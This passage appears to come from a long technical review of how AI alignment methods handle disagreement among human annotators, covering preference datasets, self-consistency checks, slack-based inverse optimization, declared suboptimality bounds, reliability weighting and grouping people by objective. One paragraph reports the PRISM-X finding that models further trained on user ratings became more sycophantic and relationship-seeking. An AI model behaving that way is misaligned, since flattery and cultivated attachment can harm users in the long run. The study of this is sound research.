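| Two kinds of refusal | Both decline, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | One or both responses contain mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, resembles the conflict between thoroughness and readability that divides the nine people choosing among answers A, B and C. Earlier research had found that annotators favor longer responses on average. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want, which an average hides.

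Annotators can also disagree because a task is underspecified. Given the database prompt, one response describes itself as a server and the other prints a command line and waits. Two annotators who disagree about these responses may want the same thing from an AI system but guess differently about what the user meant. Asking the user would resolve the disagreement, but learning more about the annotators' values would not.

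The mix of causes also depends on where the prompts come from. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic harmlessness dataset, which probably explains why safety refusals are one of the causes there but don't appear in the HelpSteer2 sample.

Zhang, Wang and their co-authors conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but their method doesn't fully support this. The coders inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a coder could find a plausible reason even for a choice made at random. When three coders labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

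The "errors" category covers mistakes in the AI responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. None of the categories covers what Xu and colleagues mean by annotation error, which is an annotator misunderstanding the instructions or pressing the wrong button. The study didn't measure how many disagreements are pure annotation error, although Xu and colleagues cite it as evidence that fewer than a quarter are.

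### Whether people agree with themselves

Asking each person the same question more than once separates noise from differences between people more directly. If one annotator always picks x and another always picks y, they differ in what they want or in how they understand the task. If both switch back and forth, their disagreement may be mostly noise.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations fail this test and that developers should check whether labels are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion but answers anyway. In other cases people form a preference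 on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different answer.

Few preference datasets repeat items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two that contain them. The first is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, received up to four responses, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest, which gave two replies at each later turn.

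In the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, then chose mostly from the middle levels. PluriHarms is therefore good for studying disagreement but can't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language encoder to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

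The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs the two prompts differ in how harmful they are. In one such pair, one prompt is about how a school records grades and the other is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. People should score the prompts in these four pairs differently, and the paper classifies 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings as differing in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues expected.

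The three pairs judged equivalent are a better test of whether people contradict themselves. A person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests, worded in different technical language, for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. For two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of the differences exceeded 30 points. So people do contradict themselves, and they seem to do it more when the wording is technical.

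The PRISM figure is uncertain too. It rose from 20% to 55% in a robustness check with a larger pool of 43,933 pairs. That pool may include many pairs of responses that deserved different scores, because Ghafouri and colleagues measured the similarity of prompts, and PRISM participants scored several different responses to the same prompt.

Ghafouri and colleagues' strictest test used 44 cases in which the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points even though the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a real but unsettled preference.

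These proportions cover only cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all the ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. Each later turn in PRISM shows two replies from one model, and these will sometimes be identical, so some of the "repeats" may have been two copies on the same screen. Inconsistent ratings of those copies would still be odd, but they wouldn't be evidence that opinions change over time.

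### What happens when inconsistent people are removed

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. If so, cleaning the data would change the objective a learner infers. However, details in their appendix imply smaller effects.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The verdicts came from repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.7% appears to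 add the two, since it equals 28 of 150. Verdicts also flip easily in PluriHarms because so many of its prompts are borderline.

A bigger problem is how they decided who was inconsistent. For this analysis they used neither repeats nor near-repeats. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed for each person and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings of the same size).

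A person who rates every self-harm prompt 100 scores zero on this measure and counts as perfectly consistent. A person who rates a question about warning signs 20 and a request for methods 90 scores higher and counts as less consistent, although the distinction is sensible. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to include such differences within a topic.

This might explain why the analysis found a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating. Someone who thinks everything in a theme is very harmful will rate it all near the top of the scale, where ratings have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the correlation as evidence that unstable annotators are more permissive. If the limit of the scale explains it, the filter would remove people partly because they have a less strict objective, and the remaining annotators would agree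 more because one side of a real disagreement had been removed.

Consistency checks also miss a kind of disagreement that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves describe. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass any retest, even though they are answering different questions. Coding the causes of disagreement by hand, as Zhang, Wang and their co-authors did, might catch this.

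A dataset in which several annotators label the same items, and each labels some items twice, would allow a much better estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items after the first showing. They estimate that repeating 5% would cost $250 on a task with a $5,000 budget. That seems cheap for a way to find out whether a seven-to-three split comes from people who consistently disagree or from ten people who each give the majority answer 70% of the time.

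### Similar responses hide disagreement

How much people disagree also depends on the options they are given. Suppose the nine people from the running example see only answer A, with features (1, 0), and a slightly less thorough version of it, with features (0.9, 0). The first scores t and the second 0.9t, so everyone who cares about thoroughness at all picks the first. They all agree, and the margin test finds an objective that fits. But their choices show only that t is positive, and the nine people still differ as much as before. The choices also put no constraint on the weight of the second feature, because a comparison can't constrain the weight of a feature that has the same value in both options.

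Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that this happens in ordinary preference datasets because language models tend to give responses that reflect similar values. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four responses to each: a language model's default answer, two responses selected to represent opposite values, and one selected to be balanced. Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival, meaning economic and physical security.

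People in every country spread widely along both dimensions, but the 21 language models that the researchers tested on the same requests did not. When answering in English, all the models clustered toward secular and self-expressive values, in a region that contained only 41% of the human scores.

Some of the spread in human scores must be noise. Each person's score on a dimension averages perhaps seven choices, each coded 0, 0.5 or 1. If people chose among the three coded responses at random, their scores would center on the middle with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Human scores did center on the middle, so the survey probably exaggerates how many people have distinct values. This noise doesn't affect the finding that the models lack variety.

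Researchers usually collect candidate responses by sampling several independently from one or more models. With four independent samples, at least one response expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. When Zhang, Milli and their co-authors instead asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't mention either kind of value.

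One experiment tested whether a lack of variety among candidate responses affects learning. An AI judge compared responses to PRISM prompts and picked whichever was closer to a given value, such as tradition, and models were then fine-tuned on those choices. When the candidates were independent samples, the fine-tuned models beat the original at expressing the value only about half the time, which is no better than chance. This was true even of PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 models. When one model had written the candidates to be diverse, the win rate was roughly 70–90%. The experiment shows that a learner can miss a preference entirely because the candidates never differed on it. It doesn't show how people would react to these models, since the same AI judge chose the responses and graded the results.

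Zhang, Milli and their co-authors used the diverse method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In each comparison, the annotator picks the best of four responses. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, so researchers don't have to infer every reason from the texts alone.

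Any dataset's disagreement rate therefore depends on the responses being judged as well as on the annotators. People will disagree more about candidates that one model writes to be diverse than about the responses users normally see, and they may disagree less about independent samples than they would about the full range of possible responses.

The form of the question also affects how much people appear to disagree. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged responses to 107 prompts, with three people per prompt accepting or rejecting each of three responses separately. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support. That is close to what chance would produce, since participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting them independently at random at that rate would give about 80%. Still, when people would accept several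 of the options, forcing them to pick one can make them look more opposed than they are. In the running example, answer C scores 0.6 for all nine people, and all nine might accept it although only two chose it.

### Different remedies need different data

Finding conflicts between people requires a record of who made each judgment, and it helps if they judged the same items. Few datasets have both good records of who made each judgment and many items judged by several people.

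| Dataset | What people judged | People | Judgments per person | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Two responses, compared | 189 | About 225 on average | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Two responses, each scored | About 1,000 | About 75 on average | 3 to 5 |
| PRISM | Up to four responses, each scored | 1,500 | Median of 19 comparisons | Usually 1 |
| PluriHarms | Prompts, each scored | 100 | 150 | 100 |
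| Community Alignment | Best of four responses | 3,603 | Median of 67 comparisons | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM, PluriHarms and Community Alignment link judgments to individual people. PRISM also has a detailed profile of each participant, but because people wrote their own prompts, they rarely judged the same thing. Kirk, Whitefield and their co-authors did find a cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and report that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. They also found that even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. Since the quality of a model's responses varies from prompt to prompt, people with identical tastes could also produce a figure like this.

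Loosening the constraints works best with some repeated items, which show how often a person slips. Sorting people into groups takes many judgments from each person, and profiles may help less than one would hope. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in harm ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Traits could not have explained a large share of the total, because most of the variance is between prompts. Still, these numbers give little reason to expect people of the same age, education or politics to share an objective.

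Voting rules need many people to judge the same options, and most need more than each person's first choice. Community Alignment records only which of four responses each person liked best, so checking it for majority cycles requires further assumptions. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have two responses per prompt, which is too few for a cycle. PluriHarms comes closest to full rankings from a large group, but its participants ranked requests by harmfulness and never saw an AI response. A system that abstains when people conflict also needs several people to judge the same items, so that it can learn where the conflicts are.

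### Judging a response is not the same as acting

All five datasets record opinions about text, whereas inverse reinforcement learning began with people's actions. Kirk, Whitefield and their co-authors call the ratings in PRISM "contextual preferences" and avoid "revealed preferences", the economists' term for preferences inferred from choices. Annotators have almost nothing at stake when they give a rating, though in PRISM the rating determined which model the participant talked to next.

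A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), came somewhat closer to observing behavior. It brought back 530 of the participants two years later to talk with four models side by side. Participants had to talk to each model long enough to form an opinion, and the researchers recorded how they chose to divide their attention beyond that. The researchers also asked how much participants would pay for a weekly subscription, though nobody had to pay. Participants preferred the two models that had been further trained on the original PRISM ratings. But these models were also more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, which the researchers warn may be bad for people in the long run. If so, people may reward behavior in a short session that they would not choose after living with its effects.

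The disagreement rates in this section don't show how often drivers or robot operators would conflict. Verbosity and format, which cause much of the disagreement about text, have no obvious counterpart in driving. Differences in skill, discounting or beliefs about the world are also more likely to produce false conflicts among people who act than among people who compare finished texts. A comparable estimate for behavior would require several people to each perform the same task more than once from the same starting points.

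## Loosening the constraints

If some conflicts come from slips or a lack of skill, a learner that rejects every objective under which any choice looks second best is too strict. It can instead let each choice fall short by some amount, called slack, and look for the objective that needs the least slack:

minimize s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, subject to w·(φ(xᵢ) − φ(y)) ≥ −sᵢ for every option y that person i passed over, and sᵢ ≥ 0.

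Here xᵢ is person i's choice, and the weights w are nonnegative and sum to one. At the solution, the slack sᵢ equals person i's regret under w. The program is linear, and it always has a solution because any weights satisfy the constraints if the slack is large enough.

### The penalty decides whose choices give way

Adding up the slack is only one possible penalty. The learner can also add up the squares, which makes one large violation worse than several small ones. It can minimize the largest slack, or it can leave out as few people as possible and fit the rest exactly. The nine people choosing among A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6) give these results:

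| Penalty | Best t | Slack per person who chose A | Slack per person who chose B | Slack per person who chose C | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total slack | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | A and C tie |
| Total squared slack | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0 | C |
| Largest slack | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | C |
| Number of people left out | 0.6 | 0 | Left out | 0 | A and C tie |

Between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6, C scores highest. Raising t by 0.01 in this range reduces the slack by 0.01 for each of the four people who chose A and increases it by 0.01 for each of the three who chose B, so the total falls until t = 0.6, where it is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Above that, A scores highest and the slack rises for everyone who chose B or C. Minimizing the largest slack instead gives t = 0.5, where the largest slack is 0.1. This is the earlier margin test with the sign reversed, since the best margin for all nine people was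 −0.1. Under the last penalty, the learner leaves out the three people who chose B, because t = 0.6 fits the other six exactly.

The choice of penalty therefore determines how one person's choice is traded against another's, even when a developer picks the penalty for convenience. Minimizing total slack gives larger groups more weight: if two more people had chosen B, five would outweigh four and the solution would move to t = 0.4. Minimizing the largest slack ignores group size, so 400 people who chose A and one who chose B would still give t = 0.5. The last penalty depends on how many people the objective leaves out, but not on how badly it fits them. It is also the hardest to compute, because the learner has to search through subsets of people, while the other three problems are convex.

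Two of the four penalties end in a tie, and small modeling decisions break the tie differently. If the learner requires each choice to win by 0.05, total slack is now smallest at t = 0.55, where C wins. But with that margin, no objective fits both the people who chose A and those who chose C, so the largest group that one objective can fit is the four who chose A. Minimizing the number of people left out therefore excludes the other five and selects A.

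The result also depends on whether each person gets one slack or each comparison does. With a separate slack for every option passed over, a person who chose B needs two slacks at t = 0.6, because A and C both beat B by 0.2. The smallest total slack is then 0.7, at t = 0.5, where C is the only best option.

Ordinary reward-model training also loosens the constraints. A Bradley–Terry fit minimizes the sum of ln(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the other response's reward. When the chosen response scores far below the other, this term is close to the size of the gap. Fitting one model to everyone's comparisons therefore penalizes large violations much as minimizing total slack does, and larger groups have more influence on the result.

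### Slack is not what people lose

At t = 0.5, each person who chose A has a slack of 0.1, but this measures the shortfall under the compromise objective. Among the people who chose A, someone whose own t is 0.8 scores A at 0.8 and C at 0.6, so they would lose 0.2 by getting C. A person with t = 1 would lose 0.4, and a person with t = 0.6 would lose nothing. All three have the same slack because they made the same choice.

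*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) discusses an asymmetry between two measures of error for a single decision-maker. The first is the regret of an observed choice under a candidate objective. The learner can compute it without knowing what the person really wants, and it is convex in the candidate, so it is easy to minimize. The second is what the person would lose if the learner acted on the candidate. Computing it requires the person's true objective, and minimizing it is generally not a convex problem. Slack programs minimize the first measure because the learner can compute it. With several people, a small total slack does not guarantee that acting on the compromise objective would leave any of them with only a small loss.

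Adding up slack across people also assumes that a slack of 0.1 means the same thing for everyone. Making each person's weights sum to one puts their scores on a common scale, but nothing in their choices shows that it is the right scale.

### Noisy data around one true objective

Slack programs come largely from inverse optimization, where researchers developed them to deal with noise. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) gives three reasons why a set of decisions may not fit any objective. The decisions may be recorded with errors, people may not choose optimally, or the model may have the wrong form, but the paper doesn't list disagreement between people as a reason.

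Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues start from data that some objective fits, and choose the weights furthest from the boundary of the consistent set. Each observed choice contributes parts of the boundary, so these are the weights that tolerate the largest change in the data. For inconsistent data they add slack, which gives

minimize κ·R(w) + average of sᵢ, subject to w·(φ(xᵢ) − φ(y)) ≥ d(xᵢ, y) − sᵢ.

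The required margin d can grow with the difference between the two options. R(w) penalizes large weights, and κ sets how much this penalty matters relative to slack. The trivial objective w = 0 still satisfies the constraints, but only if the slack for each choice equals the largest margin required for that choice.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with ten yes-or-no decisions and eight constraints. They gave the simulated expert one true weight vector and added fresh random noise to it before each of 100 training decisions. The method recovered the true weights and predicted new decisions better than a plain slack program with no margin. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on weights between −1 and 1, so the expert's inconsistency came from small fluctuations around one objective. The nine people may disagree much more than this.

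Even when there is one true objective, minimizing slack can give the wrong answer however much data the learner has. Suppose everyone's t is 0.8, but people pick A only 70% of the time and pick B and C by mistake 15% of the time each. Raising t above 0.6 increases the slack of the mistaken choices without reducing the slack of the choices of A, which already fit. So total slack is lowest at t = 0.6, where A only ties with C. Aswani and colleagues proved that two earlier slack-minimizing methods have this kind of problem. The methods measure error in the value of the objective, but the noise affects the decisions.

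Their alternative is to choose the parameters whose predicted decisions are closest to the observed ones, in average squared distance. One application is a homeowner who sets the thermostat each day after seeing the weather. The unknowns are the preferred temperature and how much comfort the homeowner will give up to save energy. Given some technical conditions, Aswani and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values if:

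- one true set of parameters generated all the decisions
- the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the circumstances
- any other parameters would lead to different decisions at least some of the time

The first condition fails when people want different things. The estimates may still converge to the parameters that predict best on average, as Aswani and colleagues proved for problems that always have a single best decision, but those parameters may not describe any of the people. They also proved that the estimation problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their search over a grid of parameters is practical for up to about five parameters.

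In *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, Gupta and Zhang (2020) split the problem into two steps. They replace several noisy observations of the same decision with the single answer closest to them overall, then find every objective that makes this answer best. If the nine people were noisy observations of one person, the corrected answer would be C, because its distances to the nine choices add up to 5.05, compared with 5.69 for A and 7.10 for B. The method would then put t between 0.4 and 0.6, after changing seven people's choices to match those of the other two.

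### Declaring how far from optimal each person may be

Instead of minimizing slack, a developer can fix it in advance. Kim and colleagues do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For each demonstrator k, the developer declares a bound εₖ on how suboptimal that person's behavior may be, and the learner keeps every objective r with

regret(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every k,

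where dₖ is that person's list of state–action frequencies. A bound of zero gives back the ordinary consistent set. The linear program is the one for several demonstrators on the same road, with one shared set of ceilings v(s), except that each person's behavior may now fall short of the ceiling by εₖ.

For the nine people, a bound of 0.1 for everyone leaves only t = 0.5. Any smaller common bound leaves no value of t, and a bound of 0.2 leaves every value from 0.4 to 0.6. If the developer declares 0.2 for the people who chose B and zero for the rest, only t = 0.6 is left. So the result depends on the declared bounds, as it depended on the penalty before, but the developer has to state the bounds openly for each person.

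The theory assumes that there is one truly optimal way to behave and that the declared bounds don't exclude the objectives that make it optimal. The learner can't check this from the data. Suppose the true shared objective is t = 0.9. Under it, the people who chose B have a regret of 0.8 and those who chose C a regret of 0.3. A bound of 0.1 for everyone still leaves an objective, t = 0.5, but it is the wrong one, and the developer gets no warning. Keeping 0.9 requires bounds of at least 0.8 for the people who chose B and 0.3 for those who chose C. Declaring a bound of 0.8 for someone who chose B amounts to saying that the choice was a serious mistake, and a developer who can say that already knows much of what the learner was supposed to find out.

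If the assumption holds, adding demonstrators can only help. A new demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when that person's regret exceeds their declared bound under some objective still in it. Kim and colleagues also prove two upper limits on the gap between the remaining objectives and the right ones, measured as the worst regret that truly optimal behavior has under any objective still in the set.

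The first result covers demonstrators who are good on average. If some weighted mixture of their behavior d is close to optimal behavior d*, and the same mixture of their bounds ε is small, then

gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences in how often each action occurs in each state.

The second result allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal, as long as their mistakes vary enough that each badly wrong objective puts someone's regret above their declared bound. Take the behavior that is optimal under a correct objective, and a wrong objective under which that behavior's regret exceeds some tolerance. Suppose one demonstrator's regret under the correct objective is within that tolerance of their bound. Suppose also that switching to the wrong objective raises the value of the optimal behavior by more than it raises the value of the demonstrator's behavior. Under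 the wrong objective, the demonstrator then trails the previously optimal behavior by more than before, and that behavior trails the best by more than the tolerance. These two shortfalls add up to more than the demonstrator's bound, so the learner rejects the wrong objective. If this happens for every such objective, the gap is at most the tolerance.

Anyone who has to guess the bounds faces a difficult trade-off, because generous bounds are less likely to rule out the true objective, but the second guarantee needs nearly exact ones. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. If people want different things, this also requires deciding whose data to hold out.

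### What the experiments with declared bounds tested

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveler elsewhere. The goal is to reach one corner. In one version, the first demonstrator knows how to use one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to an expert who knows all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knows one portal that no one else knows. Demonstrators act as if the portals they don't know weren't there.

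The comparison method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, fits one objective to everyone's behavior, assuming that better courses of action are exponentially more likely. The table gives the regret of truly optimal behavior under the learned objective, averaged over 20 random maps (lower is better).

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
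| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more informative. At any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators behave as if it weren't there, so a method that gives high reward to common behavior learns to ignore it. With declared bounds, each demonstrator imposes a separate constraint, so the one who knows the portal can rule out objectives that the other 19 would allow. This is an advantage over pooling because the minority is sometimes right.

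The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that take one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the learned model scored a correct response above a response with at most one wrong call. This win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would get.

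In both experiments, the demonstrators differ in what they know but share the same goal. The results are therefore good evidence that declared bounds can combine partial skills, but not evidence about people with different objectives. The grid experiment also used a bound of 0.1 for everyone, so it didn't test how well the method works when a developer must declare a different bound for each person.

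### Learning whom to trust

A learner can also estimate each person's reliability along with the objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) presents IRLEED, a method that uses maximum likelihood to jointly fit a shared objective θ and, for each demonstrator i, a personal bias bᵢ and a precision βᵢ. Each person acts as if the objective were θ + bᵢ, and a higher βᵢ means they pick the better action more reliably. The update to θ weights each person's data by their βᵢ, so more precise people have more influence on θ.

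In a simulated moon-landing task with imprecise and biased demonstrators, the learned policy earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, while the same algorithm without the personal terms earned 0.68 times. In the Atari game Space Invaders, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined play by a trained program with recordings of human players. IRLEED scored 910 on the combined data, and the standard algorithm scored 755. With clean data from good demonstrators, the two methods did about equally well.

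The data don't determine the shared objective θ. If the learner adds any vector to θ and subtracts it from each person's bias, the predictions stay the same. At the extreme, θ is zero and each person's bias is their whole objective. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalize large biases to avoid this, which pulls θ toward the middle of what people appear to want. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding the true shared objective.

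Suppose the learner places each of the nine people at the center of their consistent set, at t = 0.8 for those who chose A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. The shared value that minimizes the squared biases is the average, about 0.53, so C wins. This value may be a sensible compromise, but under the model it counts as the truth, and the people who chose A and B count as biased by 0.27 and −0.33.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and allow negative reliability. They multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a trust value αₖ for each person:

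P(person k prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−αₖ(r(x) − r(y))).

The learner follows a person's comparisons when αₖ is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative. Allowing negative values makes sense if some annotators deliberately answer wrongly, because someone who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as someone who always gives the right one.

Reversing the objective and every trust value together leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data can't show which side is sabotaging. Hosseini and colleagues break this symmetry by starting with a flat objective and equal trust, so that the first update follows the larger side. They describe the result as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

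Their simulations confirm this. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, and the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable expert and three adversaries. The simulations also covered all 66 ways of dividing ten experts into reliable, noisy and adversarial. When reliable experts outnumbered adversaries, the method was right about 99% of the time.

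A sincere minority can look exactly like a group of saboteurs. Suppose the nine people compare all three pairs of answers. Those who chose A rank the answers A, C, B, and those who chose B rank them in the exact reverse order, B, C, A. If the two people who chose C again split on A versus B, C beats A by five votes to four. But the pooled comparisons also favor A over B, so the learner starts to treat the people who chose B as unreliable. Once it reverses their comparisons, seven people appear to rank A first, and A wins with the help of three people who ranked it last.

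This problem is worse for people in the minority who answer consistently. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated adversaries who reversed their answers only some of the time, the method mostly ignored them, but it reversed the answers of those who opposed the majority every time. Repeated questions can show that a person has a stable preference, but a learner of this kind will treat that stability as a reason to reverse the person's answers. The method seems reasonable for tasks with a checkable right answer, but dangerous for questions of taste or value.

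### When one objective is justified

Fitting one objective makes the most sense when people's objectives are noisy versions of a common one. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia study this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. Each teacher i behaves optimally for their own weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where w* is the underlying objective and the ηᵢ are independent draws from the same noise distribution. As one possible justification, they cite the philosopher John Rawls's analogy that people may share moral rules but apply them imperfectly, just as speakers of a language share a grammar but make mistakes.

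Noothigattu and colleagues consider algorithms that match feature expectations, which means that the learned behavior has the same average features as the observed behavior. They compare these algorithms with a policy that picks one teacher at random for each run and imitates that teacher throughout. With enough teachers and long enough recordings, matching the features earns almost the same reward under w* as this random imitation. Their sufficient number of teachers is

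n ≥ 72 ln(2/δ)·d / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

for d features, a difference of at most ε and a failure probability of δ. For a single choice with two features, being within 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 53,000 people by this formula. The bound covers the worst case, so far fewer will often be enough.

Random imitation is close to optimal when the noise is small. If the noise on each weight is normal with standard deviation σ, the expected loss compared with the best policy for w* is at most proportional to dσ. More teachers don't remove this loss, because random imitation keeps copying people whose objectives differ from w*. If w* for the nine people is t = 0.5, random imitation gives answer A four times in nine, B three times and C twice, for an average score of 0.52, while always giving C would score 0.6.

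Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless prove that no algorithm can do better than random imitation in every case, even with unlimited data. Their construction resembles the running example, with one balanced option and two lopsided ones. They adjust the options so that the noise makes each one best for a third of the teachers, although the balanced one is best under w*. They then add features to build a second underlying objective that produces the same three equal groups but makes a different option best. An observer who sees only the three groups can't tell which objective is true.

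The nine people could be like-minded in this sense. If each person's t came from a normal distribution with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.35, the expected shares would match the observed split of four, three and two, and C would be the best answer under the common objective. Three separate groups at t = 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 would produce the same split. One choice per person can't distinguish these explanations, but several might, because members of a real group would keep agreeing with one another on new questions.

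## Sorting people into groups

If people seem to fall into real groups, a learner can give each group its own objective. The strictest method starts from each person's consistent set and looks for the fewest groups such that the members of each group share a nontrivial objective. The number of groups must be minimized because putting each of the nine people in their own group would always fit, but wouldn't show who agrees with whom.

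### How many groups nine people need

Two groups are enough for the nine people choosing among A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6). Nobody who chose A can share a group with anybody who chose B, but each of the two people who chose C can join either group because of the ties at t = 0.6 and t = 0.4. So there are four ways to form two groups, and the nine choices don't favor any of them.

If the learner requires each choice to beat the alternatives by a margin, ties no longer count and the people who chose C need a third group. If it allows a slack of 0.1, one group is enough.

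| What the learner requires of each choice | Fewest groups |
|---|---|
| It wins by some margin, up to 0.1 | 3 |
| It wins or ties | 2 |
| It loses by no more than 0.1 | 1 |

So the number of groups depends partly on how much error the developer decides to tolerate.

The search is easy when there is only one unknown. One method places an objective at the lowest upper limit of any interval, t = 0.4, which fits everyone who chose B or C, and then adds a second objective for those who chose A. Another method repeatedly removes the largest group that a single objective fits, which puts those who chose C with those who chose A instead. Both methods correctly find two groups.

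More features make the search much harder. There are 21,147 ways to divide nine people into groups, and the number grows very quickly with more people. *What Types are There?* (Cosaert, 2019) turns a version of the problem into graph coloring. Each person is a dot, a line joins any two people whose choices conflict, and dots joined by a line must have different colors. The smallest number of colors needed is the smallest number of groups that separates every conflicting pair.

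Separating conflicting pairs isn't always enough. Any two of the three people who each cared about a different feature (thoroughness, readability or accuracy) could share an objective, but all three could not. Their graph has no lines, so it can be colored with one color, but they still need two groups. With three or more features, the number of colors needed is only a lower limit on the number of groups.

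### Groups of shoppers

Economists study the same problem with purchases. A household that buys one basket when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes the first at least as much, and that it likes the first more if the other was cheaper. Purchases violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if a chain of these preferences leads back to its start and at least one step is strict. By Sydney Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they could have come from a continuous, concave utility function that always increases with more of any good. The requirement that more is better rules out the trivial objective, which values all baskets equally and so fits any purchases.

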